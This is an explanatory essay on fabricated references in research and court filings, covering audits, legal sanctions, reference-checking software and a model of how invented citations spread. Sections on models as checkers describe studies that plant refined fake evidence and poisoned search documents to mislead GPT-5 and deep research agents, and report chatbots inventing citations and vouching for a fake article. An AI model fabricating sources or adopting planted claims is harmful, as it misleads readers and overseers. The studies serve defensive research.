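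Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure how many papers with invented references reviewers and editors turn away.

Journals may reject many manuscripts that contain fake references. The chief executive of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. Journals reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons, so the difference does not measure how well they check references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions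 in January 2026 because of fake references.

A journal's influence is a poor guide to how many of its references are invented, except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates of invented references, and the least influential tenth had higher rates. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear relation to influence.

### Untraceable references before chatbots

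One objection to all these counts is that papers contained untraceable references long before ChatGPT. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) suppose that people rarely make up references without AI, and they knew of no reports of it. Xu and colleagues' audit suggests that untraceable references, at least, were not so rare. For instance, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr" as a 2021 conference paper, but it isn't in the proceedings. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference, so earlier years would lead us to expect more than half of the 1.61% found in 2025. Some of the older cases are altered references, and others may point to internal reports that the public can't see.

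The objection is a good reason not to blame AI for every failed search, but it does not explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues found a sharp rise even after subtracting the older failures, and so did teams that checked references by hand. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* reports 30 invented references, all in papers from 2025 and 2026, after manual checks of 464 candidates. Bienz and colleagues' count of zero for 2021 is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the earlier rate in Xu and colleagues' data, about 350 papers would contain only three affected ones, and a small sample could miss them by chance.

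It is harder to show that AI caused the rise. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and found that arXiv subfields with more of it had more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had higher rates of invented references. Together with the timing, this makes AI the most likely main cause, though Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers.

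None of the audits can establish how a particular reference came about. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent ACL paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author could have copied it without using a chatbot.

### Real works cited badly

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet audit was "simplistic". He objected that it treats incidental references the same as those on which a paper's conclusions depend. He thinks AI citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, rather than wholly invented, are the "bigger and more important problem".

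The available figures support him on how common bad citations of real works are. Major errors affect about 8% of quotations in medical papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are invented. The first rate is roughly thirty times the second, although one is per quotation and the other per reference. But almost all the errors behind the 8% figure were made by human authors before chatbots. The audits don't show how many such errors AI has added, because they test only whether works exist and, in some cases, whether the details are right. Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem.

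Their data do offer some evidence of bias. In papers with invented references, the genuine references also favour productive and highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers do. Zhao and colleagues think that chatbots suggested many of these genuine references too. If they are right, AI is shifting credit towards famous researchers through far more references than just the invented ones. But inexperienced authors might also cite the best-known names without AI, and the comparison doesn't rule this out.

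There is little evidence on how much the fabricated references mattered to the papers that cited them. Topaz and colleagues did not record what each one was supposed to support, so nobody can say how many of the 2,810 papers would have to change their conclusions without them. They did find that review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers, which is worrying because doctors and other researchers rely on reviews to summarise the evidence.

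An invented reference may also be a sign of the errors that concern Hosseini, because authors who cite a work that doesn't exist may not have read their other references either. İlter found that the paper with four fabricated references also had more wrong identifiers on real works than any other in the sample. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to read the real sources cited in affected papers and in similar unaffected ones, and compare how often those sources support the claims.

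## By 2026: Penalties, reference checkers and AI judges

Courts have punished false citations more openly than publishers have, because a false citation in court harms an opponent who can complain to the judge, while few readers of a journal article complain about an invented reference. Even so, the court cases also show how much checkers miss.

### False citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injured knee filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge. When the judge demanded copies, the man's lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

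The publicity did not stop other lawyers from doing the same. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Lee (2026) counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the United Kingdom alone by 28 October 2026. The list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or made public, and it will grow faster as lawyers learn what to look for. We can't infer from it what share of court documents contain false citations.

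The day after Lee published this count, the High Court in London ruled on a decision to prosecute a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service decided on 21 April 2026 to continue the prosecution. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record only in October, and it then emerged that *R v J* does not exist.

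The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The boy's lawyers objected that the legal propositions she relied on were not in that case either. If they were right, she had replaced a fabricated reference with a real case that did not support her argument.

According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome. The outcome depended on whether the propositions were wrong in law, and the judges rejected every criticism of them. Judges know the law well enough to do this, but a reader who relies on a citation because they can't judge the claim doesn't have this protection. The judges did not explain where *R v J* came from or mention AI, so the judgment doesn't establish that a chatbot invented it.

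The same prosecution service had already admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reports that the service's own junior barrister questioned the cases shortly before the other side did, and Rose adds that the errors came to light before the hearing. Managers then reviewed 78 cases handled by the lawyer responsible, found no similar problem and judged the work to be otherwise good. A lawyer's record may therefore give colleagues little warning, though 78 cases are too few to rule out a problem in up to about 4% of that lawyer's work.

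In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the English High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on another person's AI research, just as they are responsible for the work of a trainee.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer corrected only the visible error in his brief. In January, the defendants complained to the judge that some of the quotations and legal rules in the plaintiffs' brief were made up. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

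The correction made the brief harder to check. Software could have searched the real cases for the quoted words and found them missing. Without the quotation marks, only someone who read the cases could discover that the cases did not support the brief. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI committee, had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He complained that the defendants should have discussed the matter with him before going to the court. The judge replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when quotations are fabricated.

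Brinsa also reports that a federal prosecutor filed fabricated quotations and misstated what several cases had decided. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's office for professional responsibility found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour in what he told the court after the errors came to light, and referred him to the unit that decides on discipline. A lawyer who fears a penalty for the original error has a reason to hide its cause, so courts probably learn less than they could about how false citations arise.

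### What publishers do

Publishers have no opposing party to alert them to fabricated references, and most of their measures apply before publication. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspicious references to their authors. It usually rejects a manuscript if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the work. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals.

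Conferences and publishers have also issued rules for authors. According to Xu and colleagues, guidelines from the 2026 ICLR conference on AI warn against fabricated citations, and the engineering publisher IEEE requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure rules alone seem weak, since the high-performance computing conferences had them and still published untraceable references. Researchers appear to want stronger measures. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 74.5% thought peer review ineffective at catching citation errors, and 70.2% strongly supported automated checks.

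Authors have faced little risk of a penalty once a paper is published. When Topaz and colleagues carried out their Lancet audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Some of those papers were only weeks old, and many publishers may not have known about the problem until the audit.

### Should journals retract the papers?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, wrote a commentary to accompany the audit. Retraction Watch reports that they want journals to retract papers with hallucinated references. They argue that anyone who agrees to be an author of a paper takes responsibility for all of its content, and that retractions might lead others to check their references more carefully.

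David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper whose conclusions rest on fabricated references but correct one with a couple of incidental fakes, which he thinks are often honest mistakes. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, adds that research misconduct involves intent and that universities, not publishers, have to establish it.

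Bauchner and Rivara's rule is easy to apply once somebody has confirmed that a work does not exist. Applied to the audit, it would mean retracting up to 2,810 papers, many of which have results that don't depend on the false reference. Resnik's rule would spare those papers, but it requires much more work from editors, who have to determine what each false reference was supposed to support and whether the argument holds without it.

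Readers who commented on the article disagreed too. One argued that a fabricated reference proves that the authors neither read what they cited nor wrote the paper. Another replied that authors also cite real papers that don't support their claims, or leave out contrary evidence, and asked whether journals should retract those papers too. This is a strong objection to automatic retraction. The authors who ignored the critical findings on beta amyloid cited only real papers, yet they probably misled more readers than an invented reference in a background paragraph would.

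Bauchner and Rivara's better argument is deterrence, but heavier penalties may not be what is missing. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate, looking up a reference is worthwhile if an invented one would cost the author more than about 15 minutes. If a retraction costs 200 hours of work (a guess), the check saves time on average when the chance that a false reference leads to retraction is greater than

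15 minutes ÷ 12,000 minutes ≈ 0.13%

That is about one in 800. Even a small risk of retraction should therefore persuade an author to check references from a chatbot. Authors who don't check have probably never considered the risk, which fits Topaz's view that many of these cases are honest mistakes. A few well-publicised retractions might change their habits as much as a strict rule would.

An editor could also treat a confirmed fake as a reason to examine the rest of the paper. The authors would have to produce every source and show the passage they relied on, and the journal would retract the paper if its main claims lacked support. This would take more work than automatic retraction, but it could uncover unsupported citations, which are far more common than fakes.

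### How a reference checker works

Topaz and his colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues wrote for their audit of conference papers, shows what this involves:

1. A program called GROBID finds the references in the PDF and splits each into its title, authors, year and place of publication.
2. The software looks for the title among its own earlier results, then in the computer science catalogue DBLP and in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. It stops when it finds a match.
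3. If it finds none, a language model extracts the details from the original text again, in case the first program misread them, and the search restarts.
4. The software compares the title in the reference with the closest title it has found, and flags the reference if their similarity is below 0.9.
5. People search for each flagged work by hand and decide whether the reference is valid.

The similarity score uses the *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single characters that one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one title into the other. A common way to convert this into a score is

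similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer title

The threshold of 0.9 allows a difference of roughly one or two words in a long title. This leaves room for typing errors but also lets some serious changes through. Adding the word "not" and a space to an 80-character title gives a similarity of 1 − 4 ÷ 84, or about 0.95, so the reference would pass even though its title now means the opposite.

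Shortening a cited title can cause a false alarm. One 2021 conference paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The software could not match it, but people eventually found a paper by the same authors, at the same conference, with a much longer title that begins similarly. Xu and colleagues classed the citation as an altered reference.

The same software gave very different results on references from chatbots and on references from published papers.

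| Source of the references | Share flagged | Flagged references that were invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Lists written by 13 language models | 50.3% | 98% (392 of a sample of 400) |
| Papers at eight conferences | 0.12% | 29% (739 of 2,530) |

The difference comes from how common invalid references are. About half of the models' references were invalid, so nearly every flag was correct. In published papers, only about one reference in 3,000 was confirmed as invalid, so even a checker that rarely flags a valid reference will produce more false alarms than correct flags. Of the 2,530 flagged references in the conference papers, 1,301 were to real works that the software had failed to match, and 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources. An editor who rejected papers because of a flag would usually be wrong.

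This is why people have to examine the flags, and the main burden is the time it takes. At the average rate of 4.5 flags per 100 papers, the 5,287 papers in the audit from NeurIPS 2025 would produce about 240 flags, which would take one person about 30 working days to check at the pace of the audit's 16 assistants. Screening every submission to a conference would produce several times as many. It would be quicker to ask each paper's authors for a copy of any flagged work, since an author who has read it can supply one in minutes.

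Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that the software had passed and found none that were invalid. This is reassuring about the software, but the sample is too small to pin down the total. Even with no failures in the sample, up to about 0.75% of the passed references could still be invalid. Among 2.2 million references, that would be around 16,000, many times the 739 that the team confirmed.

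### What passes an existence check

This kind of title search doesn't check authors, so a reference with a real title and invented co-authors will pass. Xu and colleagues compared only titles because they were looking for untraceable works, not every kind of error. Comparing authors as well would catch more altered references but raise more false alarms over initials, accents and shortened author lists.

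An invented work can pass a reference check if a catalogue already lists it. Xu and colleagues describe a reference to a 2018 article on detecting malicious changes to computer chips. Google Scholar lists the article because a group of researchers has cited it, but nobody could find it, and the volume and page numbers do not match the journal's records. Software that accepted the listing as proof would pass the reference, but the assistants looked for the article itself and classed it as untraceable.

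A reference checker that only confirms that a source exists will also pass a fabricated quotation from a real source. The corrected brief in *Leiske* would pass even a search for the quoted words, so publishers and courts would also need to automate checks of whether each source supports the claim it is cited for if they wanted to check every citation.

### Language models as checkers

In tests by Xu and colleagues, language models failed even at checking whether references exist. The researchers gave 13 models 100 references from their audit, half of them valid and half invalid, one at a time. With web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, the models classified an average of 38% correctly, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 36%. Only ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did better than chance, scoring 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

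Scores so far below chance suggest that the references were misleading. The valid ones may have come from the 1,301 that the software failed to match and people then traced. If so, many valid references looked wrong, while the invalid ones had looked convincing enough to pass peer review. The models would probably do better on a typical reference list, but editors need help most with the difficult cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more thoroughly.

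A model should be better at checking whether a source supports a claim when it has the whole source. In Khan and colleagues' experiments on debate, a language model that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. But a 7,000-token story is an easy source. A scientific claim may depend on a table, a technical definition or a paywalled paper, and a model without the source has to judge the evidence by how plausible it looks.

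### GPT-5 and invented evidence

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how easily plausible evidence misleads a model in that position. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. The hardest stayed close to the article but distorted its meaning. GPT-4.1 then invented three pieces of evidence for each claim and improved them in rounds, with one copy of the model criticising the evidence and another rewriting it in response.

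One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones in Latin America. The first draft written for it was a social media comment by someone expecting to be offline. After one round, it was a report on an unnamed television network. After three rounds, it was a segment on Televisión Nacional de Chile that included interviews with local astronomers.

The researchers showed each claim and its evidence to seven models, which rated their belief in the claim from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or less counted as rejecting the claim.

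| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easiest false claims rejected | Hardest false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| First draft | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| After one round | 76.6% | 38.8% |
| After three rounds | 63.0% | 25.6% |

On the hardest claims, GPT-5's false positive rate rose from 4.7% to 74.4%. Poor evidence did no harm and may even have made the model more suspicious, but refined evidence misled it, and a single refined piece substantially raised its average belief. Reasoning did not help. Qwen-turbo's belief in the hardest claims was 4.05 out of 5 when it reasoned before answering and 3.36 when it did not.

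The models had a hard task, because the prompt told them to judge the claim on the evidence provided and they had no way to look anything up. A careful person might have done no better. Two misinformation experts, who also looked nothing up, rated 200 pieces of the evidence and gave 89.5% of them at least 3 out of 5 for credibility. It would have been reasonable to believe the claim more if a national broadcaster really had interviewed astronomers about the eclipse, but the models wrongly assumed that the interview had taken place.

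Most of the evidence consisted of invented reports rather than formal references. After three rounds, about a quarter of the pieces named one of five major news organisations, and fewer than 5% named a leading journal, so the results don't measure how far a fake journal reference would sway a model.

Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which another model analyses the evidence and adds a warning about its purpose. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5 rejected 64.4% of the hardest claims, up from 25.6% without them. But the instructions called for a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, and good evidence for a true claim also implies this. The researchers tested the warnings only on false claims, so their results don't show whether the warnings help a model tell good evidence from bad or just make it more sceptical of everything.

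### Research agents and planted documents

Letting the model search should help, because it can look for confirmation. In July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* on deep research systems, which are agents that plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the results the agents' searches could return, without putting anything on the public web.

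The team tested two open-source systems, each with three language models. No report adopted the false conclusion when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. The team did not count reports that only mentioned the conclusion or argued against it.

More documents made little difference to the rate, which was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Several documents that make the same unsupported claim should not add much, so the agents behaved sensibly in this respect, but they accepted the first document too readily.

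Appearance mattered more. Documents written like research papers persuaded the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions also persuaded them more often than those attributed to obscure ones (61.0% against 46.2%). In a separate test, this gap was much wider for Google's Gemini Deep Research (54% against 8%). Distrusting obscure institutions is only a partial safeguard, because anyone who invents a document can also attribute it to a prestigious one.

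Before the experiment, five models with web search examined every document, and the team kept only those that all five judged to be misleading. The five included the three models that ran the open-source systems. A model could therefore judge a document misleading when asked to check it and still rely on it when writing a report.

The timing of the exposure supports this explanation. The false conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared at the start of the research, and in 85.5% when the documents appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Agents that saw the documents early had more chances to find contrary evidence, though they often failed to use those chances.

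Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, one of the systems. Without them, 60–76% of its reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. When the agent was told to treat whatever it found as unverified until other sources confirmed it, the range fell to 37–57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, the range fell to 20–58%. With both defences it was 15–62%, and the weakest model did slightly worse than with either alone. The second agent searched the same collection, including the planted documents, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

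These rates apply only to agents that can access a misleading document, and the experiment can't show how often that happens on the real web. But they suggest that a support check works best as a separate task. An agent that checks a citation should get the claim and the cited source, and look for confirmation in sources that don't depend on the cited one.

Some judgments that people want from AI overseers can't be checked against a source. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done hardly better than chance. A model that can't judge the proposals themselves may have to rely on how well supported they look, and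 invented references would make them look better supported.

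## An estimate of how far invented evidence can spread

An invented reference that gets past its author, the reviewers and the editor stays in print, where later authors and research agents can reuse it. Nobody seems to have followed a set of invented references from the draft into later papers, so any estimate has to combine a few measured rates with guesses. The guesses, labelled "assumed", show how the result depends on each input and are not forecasts.

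### From manuscript to print

Zhao and colleagues measured two of the filters. On arXiv, 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, and 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints were still there after journal publication. Multiplying the two gives

0.788 × 0.853 ≈ 0.67

so about 67 of every 100 invented references in submitted manuscripts would reach a journal.

This figure is only illustrative, because no group of manuscripts went through both filters. The first rate comes mostly from physics, mathematics and computer science, and the second from biology. Multiplying them also assumes that references that pass moderation are as likely as others to survive peer review. The second rate leaves out preprints that journals rejected, which makes 0.67 too high for manuscripts in general. But 0.67 is too low for the many manuscripts that go straight to a journal, because no moderator screens them.

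Whatever the exact value, authors can remove far more fakes by checking their own references than moderators and reviewers do. In the biomedical test without search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 13% of its references, so authors who take 1,000 references from it receive about 130 fakes. If we assume they look up nine in ten, 13 fakes remain in their manuscripts and about nine reach print. If we assume they look up half, 65 remain and 44 reach print. Even if moderators and reviewers caught twice as many as they do now, 26 of those 65 would still reach print.

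### A model of copying

In Simkin and Roychowdhury's misprint model, a citer who consults the original corrects the details and cites the work anyway. An invented work has no original. A citer who looks for it finds nothing and presumably drops it, so that line of copying ends. The model therefore needs a change:

1. A paper contains an invented reference, and m later papers draw on its reference list.
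2. Each of those papers would take this particular reference with probability c.
3. Before using it, the citer looks for the work with probability v, and drops the reference on finding nothing.
4. Each paper that keeps the reference becomes a new source, with m later papers drawing on its list.

(The second step borrows from another model in Simkin and Roychowdhury's work, in which a scientist picks a few papers at random, cites them and copies a fraction of their references.) The average number of later papers that copy the reference from one paper containing it is

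k = m × c × (1 − v)

This is the *reproduction number*, a term from the study of epidemics. The first paper leads to k copies on average, those lead to k² more, and so on. The expected number of appearances, including the first, is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The formula holds only if k is below 1. At 1 or above, each round of copying is at least as large as the last, and the sum has no limit. Real copying would stop when there were no authors left to do it. *A SIR epidemic model for citation dynamics* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) fits an epidemic model to well-cited physics papers, partly to estimate how many people could ever cite each one.

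All values of m, c and v in the table are assumed.

| Case | m | c | v | k | Expected appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely copied | 10 | 2% | 30% | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Rarely copied, no checks | 10 | 2% | 0% | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Often copied | 10 | 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 5 |
| Often copied, half as many checks | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 10 |
| Often copied, twice as many checks | 10 | 10% | 40% | 0.60 | 2.5 |

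When authors seldom copy, it hardly matters whether they check. When they copy a lot, halving the checks doubles the number of appearances.

A simple count shows which rows are realistic for an average reference. Suppose the number of papers and the length of their reference lists stay the same from year to year, and authors copy a share s of their references from other papers' lists. Each copied reference comes from an older one, so the average reference is copied directly s times, and m × c must average s. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that s was about 0.8 for physics before 2003. If we assume v is 20%, k would be 0.64 and an invented reference would appear 2.8 times.

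In the survey by Xu and colleagues, however, only 4.8% of researchers mainly copied entries from other papers. With s at 0.048 and the same v, k falls to 0.04 and the total to 1.04. Some of the other researchers must find works in a colleague's reference list and then download the entry, but the download should fail if the work doesn't exist, so it acts as a check. The "often copied" rows, where m × c is 1, therefore describe an unusually attractive reference, unless the literature is growing fast. If output doubled before the copies appeared, the average reference would have 2s copies.

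Outcomes also vary widely around the average. If papers copy independently of each other and k is 0.8, about 45% of invented references never spread beyond the first paper. A few spread so widely that the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice its mean. A famous fake with hundreds of citations is therefore poor evidence of how far a typical one spreads.

### Non-existent works with many citations

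The best-known example is older than chatbots. The publisher Elsevier made up an article, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two co-authors, to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, noticed that papers were citing it. Harzing (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, reported nearly 400 citations. By November 2020 Google Scholar showed 1,180, according to a Rutgers web page (2020). Part of the difference may come from the database, because the earlier count used Web of Science, which covers fewer publications.

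Most of these authors probably did not copy the reference from one another. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blames careless writing and quality control, and possibly a bug in the referencing or proofing system. According to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, she also accepts that some authors may have forgotten to delete the template's sample text. In the model's terms, one source had an enormous m, and there may have been no second round of copying. The case can't be used to estimate k, but it shows that hundreds of papers can pass review with the same non-existent work in their reference lists.

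Ben Williamson, an education researcher, describes a more recent case in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, the opening of which is reproduced in Pam (2026). In December 2025 an author submitted a manuscript to a journal that Williamson edits. It cited an article under his name, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. A web search turned up the same title with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different journal, year and page range. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay found that Google Scholar listed 43 citations of it.

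Tay suggests several sources for the 43. People may have copied the reference from papers or from Google Scholar, and chatbots may have found it on the web or invented similar references that Google Scholar merged with it. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which would point to human error. But Tay warns that these papers come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong.

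Models may well have invented this title more than once. Digital Humanities Now's summary of *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes the title as a predictable combination of real authors, journals and keywords. The two versions that Williamson found also suggest repeated invention, because they share the title but almost no other details, and someone who copies an entry usually copies the volume and page numbers too. The method that Simkin and Roychowdhury used on misprints could distinguish copying from repeated invention by checking whether many papers give the same volume and page numbers, which would indicate copying, or each gives different ones.

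Models seem to invent the same reference less often on specialised subjects. Topaz and colleagues gave their 26 models 50 published passages that had each cited a fabricated reference. The models produced the same identifier as the published fake in 0.1% of cases, and the average similarity of the titles was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated titles share many letters, so 0.34 is probably little more than chance. Many titles would be plausible for a sentence in a medical paper, whereas "Education governance and datafication" combines three keywords from one researcher's field.

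Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both worry that new models will learn fakes from the papers in their training data. The same result shows that models have rarely repeated these fakes so far, but many of them must have appeared too late for the older models to have seen.

### How often papers repeat the same invented reference

Xu and colleagues list ten wrong titles that recur in the eight conferences they studied. The most frequent, the AugMix title, appears in 16 papers, and the least frequent appears in two. The ten account for 48 of the 739 invalid citations, so at least 38 citations are repeats and at most 701 errors are distinct. Dividing 739 by 701 gives 1.05 appearances per error, which corresponds to a k of about 0.05.

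That is close to the "rarely copied" case, but it is weak evidence. The list may omit other titles that appear twice. It also covers only eight conferences, and the wrong AugMix title has 220 citations in Google Scholar, so the sample contains only a small part of the copying. But the list may also overstate how far invented works spread, because AugMix is a real paper and the list does not separate wrong citations of real papers from citations of works that don't exist.

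There is some direct evidence that authors repeat invented references. According to HealthDay (2026), Topaz said that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references found in the Lancet audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews. He did not say how many.

Large audits could miss this kind of spread. Zhao and colleagues' count leaves out an invented reference once several papers have cited it. Suppose that three citing papers are enough to exclude it and that copying is random. The count would then miss about 7% of all appearances of invented references at a k of 0.14, and about 84% at a k of 0.8. Their totals therefore can't show which value is nearer the truth.

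They did find that some references lead to Google Scholar entries based only on citations in other papers, not on a real publication. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four repositories. Copying would produce this rise, though more frequent invention of the same titles would have a similar effect.

### When copies make a fake look real

The model treats v as fixed, but a search for the work becomes less useful as copies accumulate. Tay explains that when Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]", built only from citations in other papers. He thinks it probably does so only after several papers have cited the work. The entry has no abstract and usually no link, but it has a citation count.

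In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects and found 69 with at least one reference they couldn't verify. A researcher who searches for the title of such a reference may find other papers citing it and take them as confirmation that the source exists.

Chatbots can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva article, it answered that the article existed and gave as its source a page from another journal that had cited the fake. The paid version sometimes identified the fake by finding a social media post about it, but its answers varied with the prompt.

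Suppose m × c is 1, and half of citers detect the fake before Google Scholar lists it but only a tenth do afterwards (all assumed values). Then k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected number of appearances rises from 2 to 10 if the reference spreads entirely after it is listed. A few early copies, which may be a matter of luck, can change how far a fake spreads. People who know about this problem can easily make a better check that a work exists by searching the catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which Tay points out do not appear to create entries for unmatched references, though opening the work itself is the best check.

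### When the claim spreads without the reference

Later authors may repeat the claim and cite the real paper where they found it. The invented reference stays in that paper's reference list, so a check that the later papers' sources exist will succeed. A check that the cited paper supports the claim will also succeed, because that paper does make the claim. Greenberg described this kind of amplification, but here the chain of citations does not lead back to any experiments.

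Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations in medical papers are second-hand, which gives a rough idea of the average reproduction number. By the same counting argument as before, a claim that a paper takes from a source leads to about 0.053 second-hand citations of that paper. The reproduction number for an ordinary claim is then 0.053, and the claim appears in 1.06 papers on average.

The average says little about review articles, which people cite precisely for claims that come from elsewhere. Consider a review which states that a drug is safe for children and cites an invented trial. Suppose that 200 later papers cite the review, 5% of them for this claim, and that 90% of those authors do not look for the trial (all assumed). Then

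200 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 9

papers repeat the claim. If these are ordinary papers, they pass it on at the average rate, which brings the total to about 9.5, or 10.5 with the review. Only one of these papers has an invented reference in its list. A journal that checked every reference in the others would find nothing wrong, and a doctor who looked up the claim would see about ten papers in agreement. By the telephone effect, some of the later versions may also have dropped a qualification, such as the children's ages.

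To catch the error, someone has to follow the chain one step further back. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, studied a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, knowledge grows one unit at a time, and each new unit builds on one older unit, more often a popular one. A new unit has a fixed probability of containing an error of its own, and everything built on an error is also false. Each new unit also has some probability of triggering a check that goes back a fixed number of steps. If the check finds an error, the false units along that path become publicly known as false, and nobody builds on them again.

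Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that errors die out if checks are frequent enough and go back far enough. If checks are too rare or too shallow, an error can keep producing false descendants forever. An existence check is shallower than any check in their model, because it doesn't examine whether even the nearest source is right. In the drug example, a check on a later paper has to go back two steps, to the review's own reference list.

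The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that whoever finds an error makes it public, which many of the researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey would not do. On the other hand, each unit in the model has only one source, while a real claim about a drug may have other support and so can rightly survive the loss of one reference.

Retracting the review would help less than one might expect. In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) studied 25,480 retracted articles and describe how such papers continue to influence research through new citations. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) discusses models in which people learn a false finding and may then learn of its retraction. People eventually stop passing on news, so some hear the finding but never the correction. In these models, a retraction spreads better when the false finding is widely known. The safety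 of a drug might be widely discussed, but most background claims are not. A notice attached to the review also won't reach somebody who read the claim in one of the nine later papers.

### What a spot check finds

An overseer who cannot check every reference may check a few at random. If a list has N references and F of them are fake, the chance that the check misses them all is

(N − F) ÷ N × (N − F − 1) ÷ (N − 1) × …

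with one factor for each reference checked.

| References | Fakes | References checked | Chance of finding a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 19% |
| 40 | 9 | 4 | 66% |
| 30 | 18 | 2 | 85% |

The last row matches the worst paper that Topaz describes from the Lancet audit, and nine is the most invalid references that Xu and colleagues found in one paper. A single fake is much more typical. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 88.7% of the papers with invalid references had only one. A reviewer would have to look up 38 of 40 references to have a 95% chance of finding the only fake.

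Fakes cluster in some papers, such as the one that contained seven of the 30 in *Testing Our Foundations*. Spot checks are good at catching such papers, which may help explain why single fakes are so common in print, since reviewers are more likely to have rejected the papers with many.

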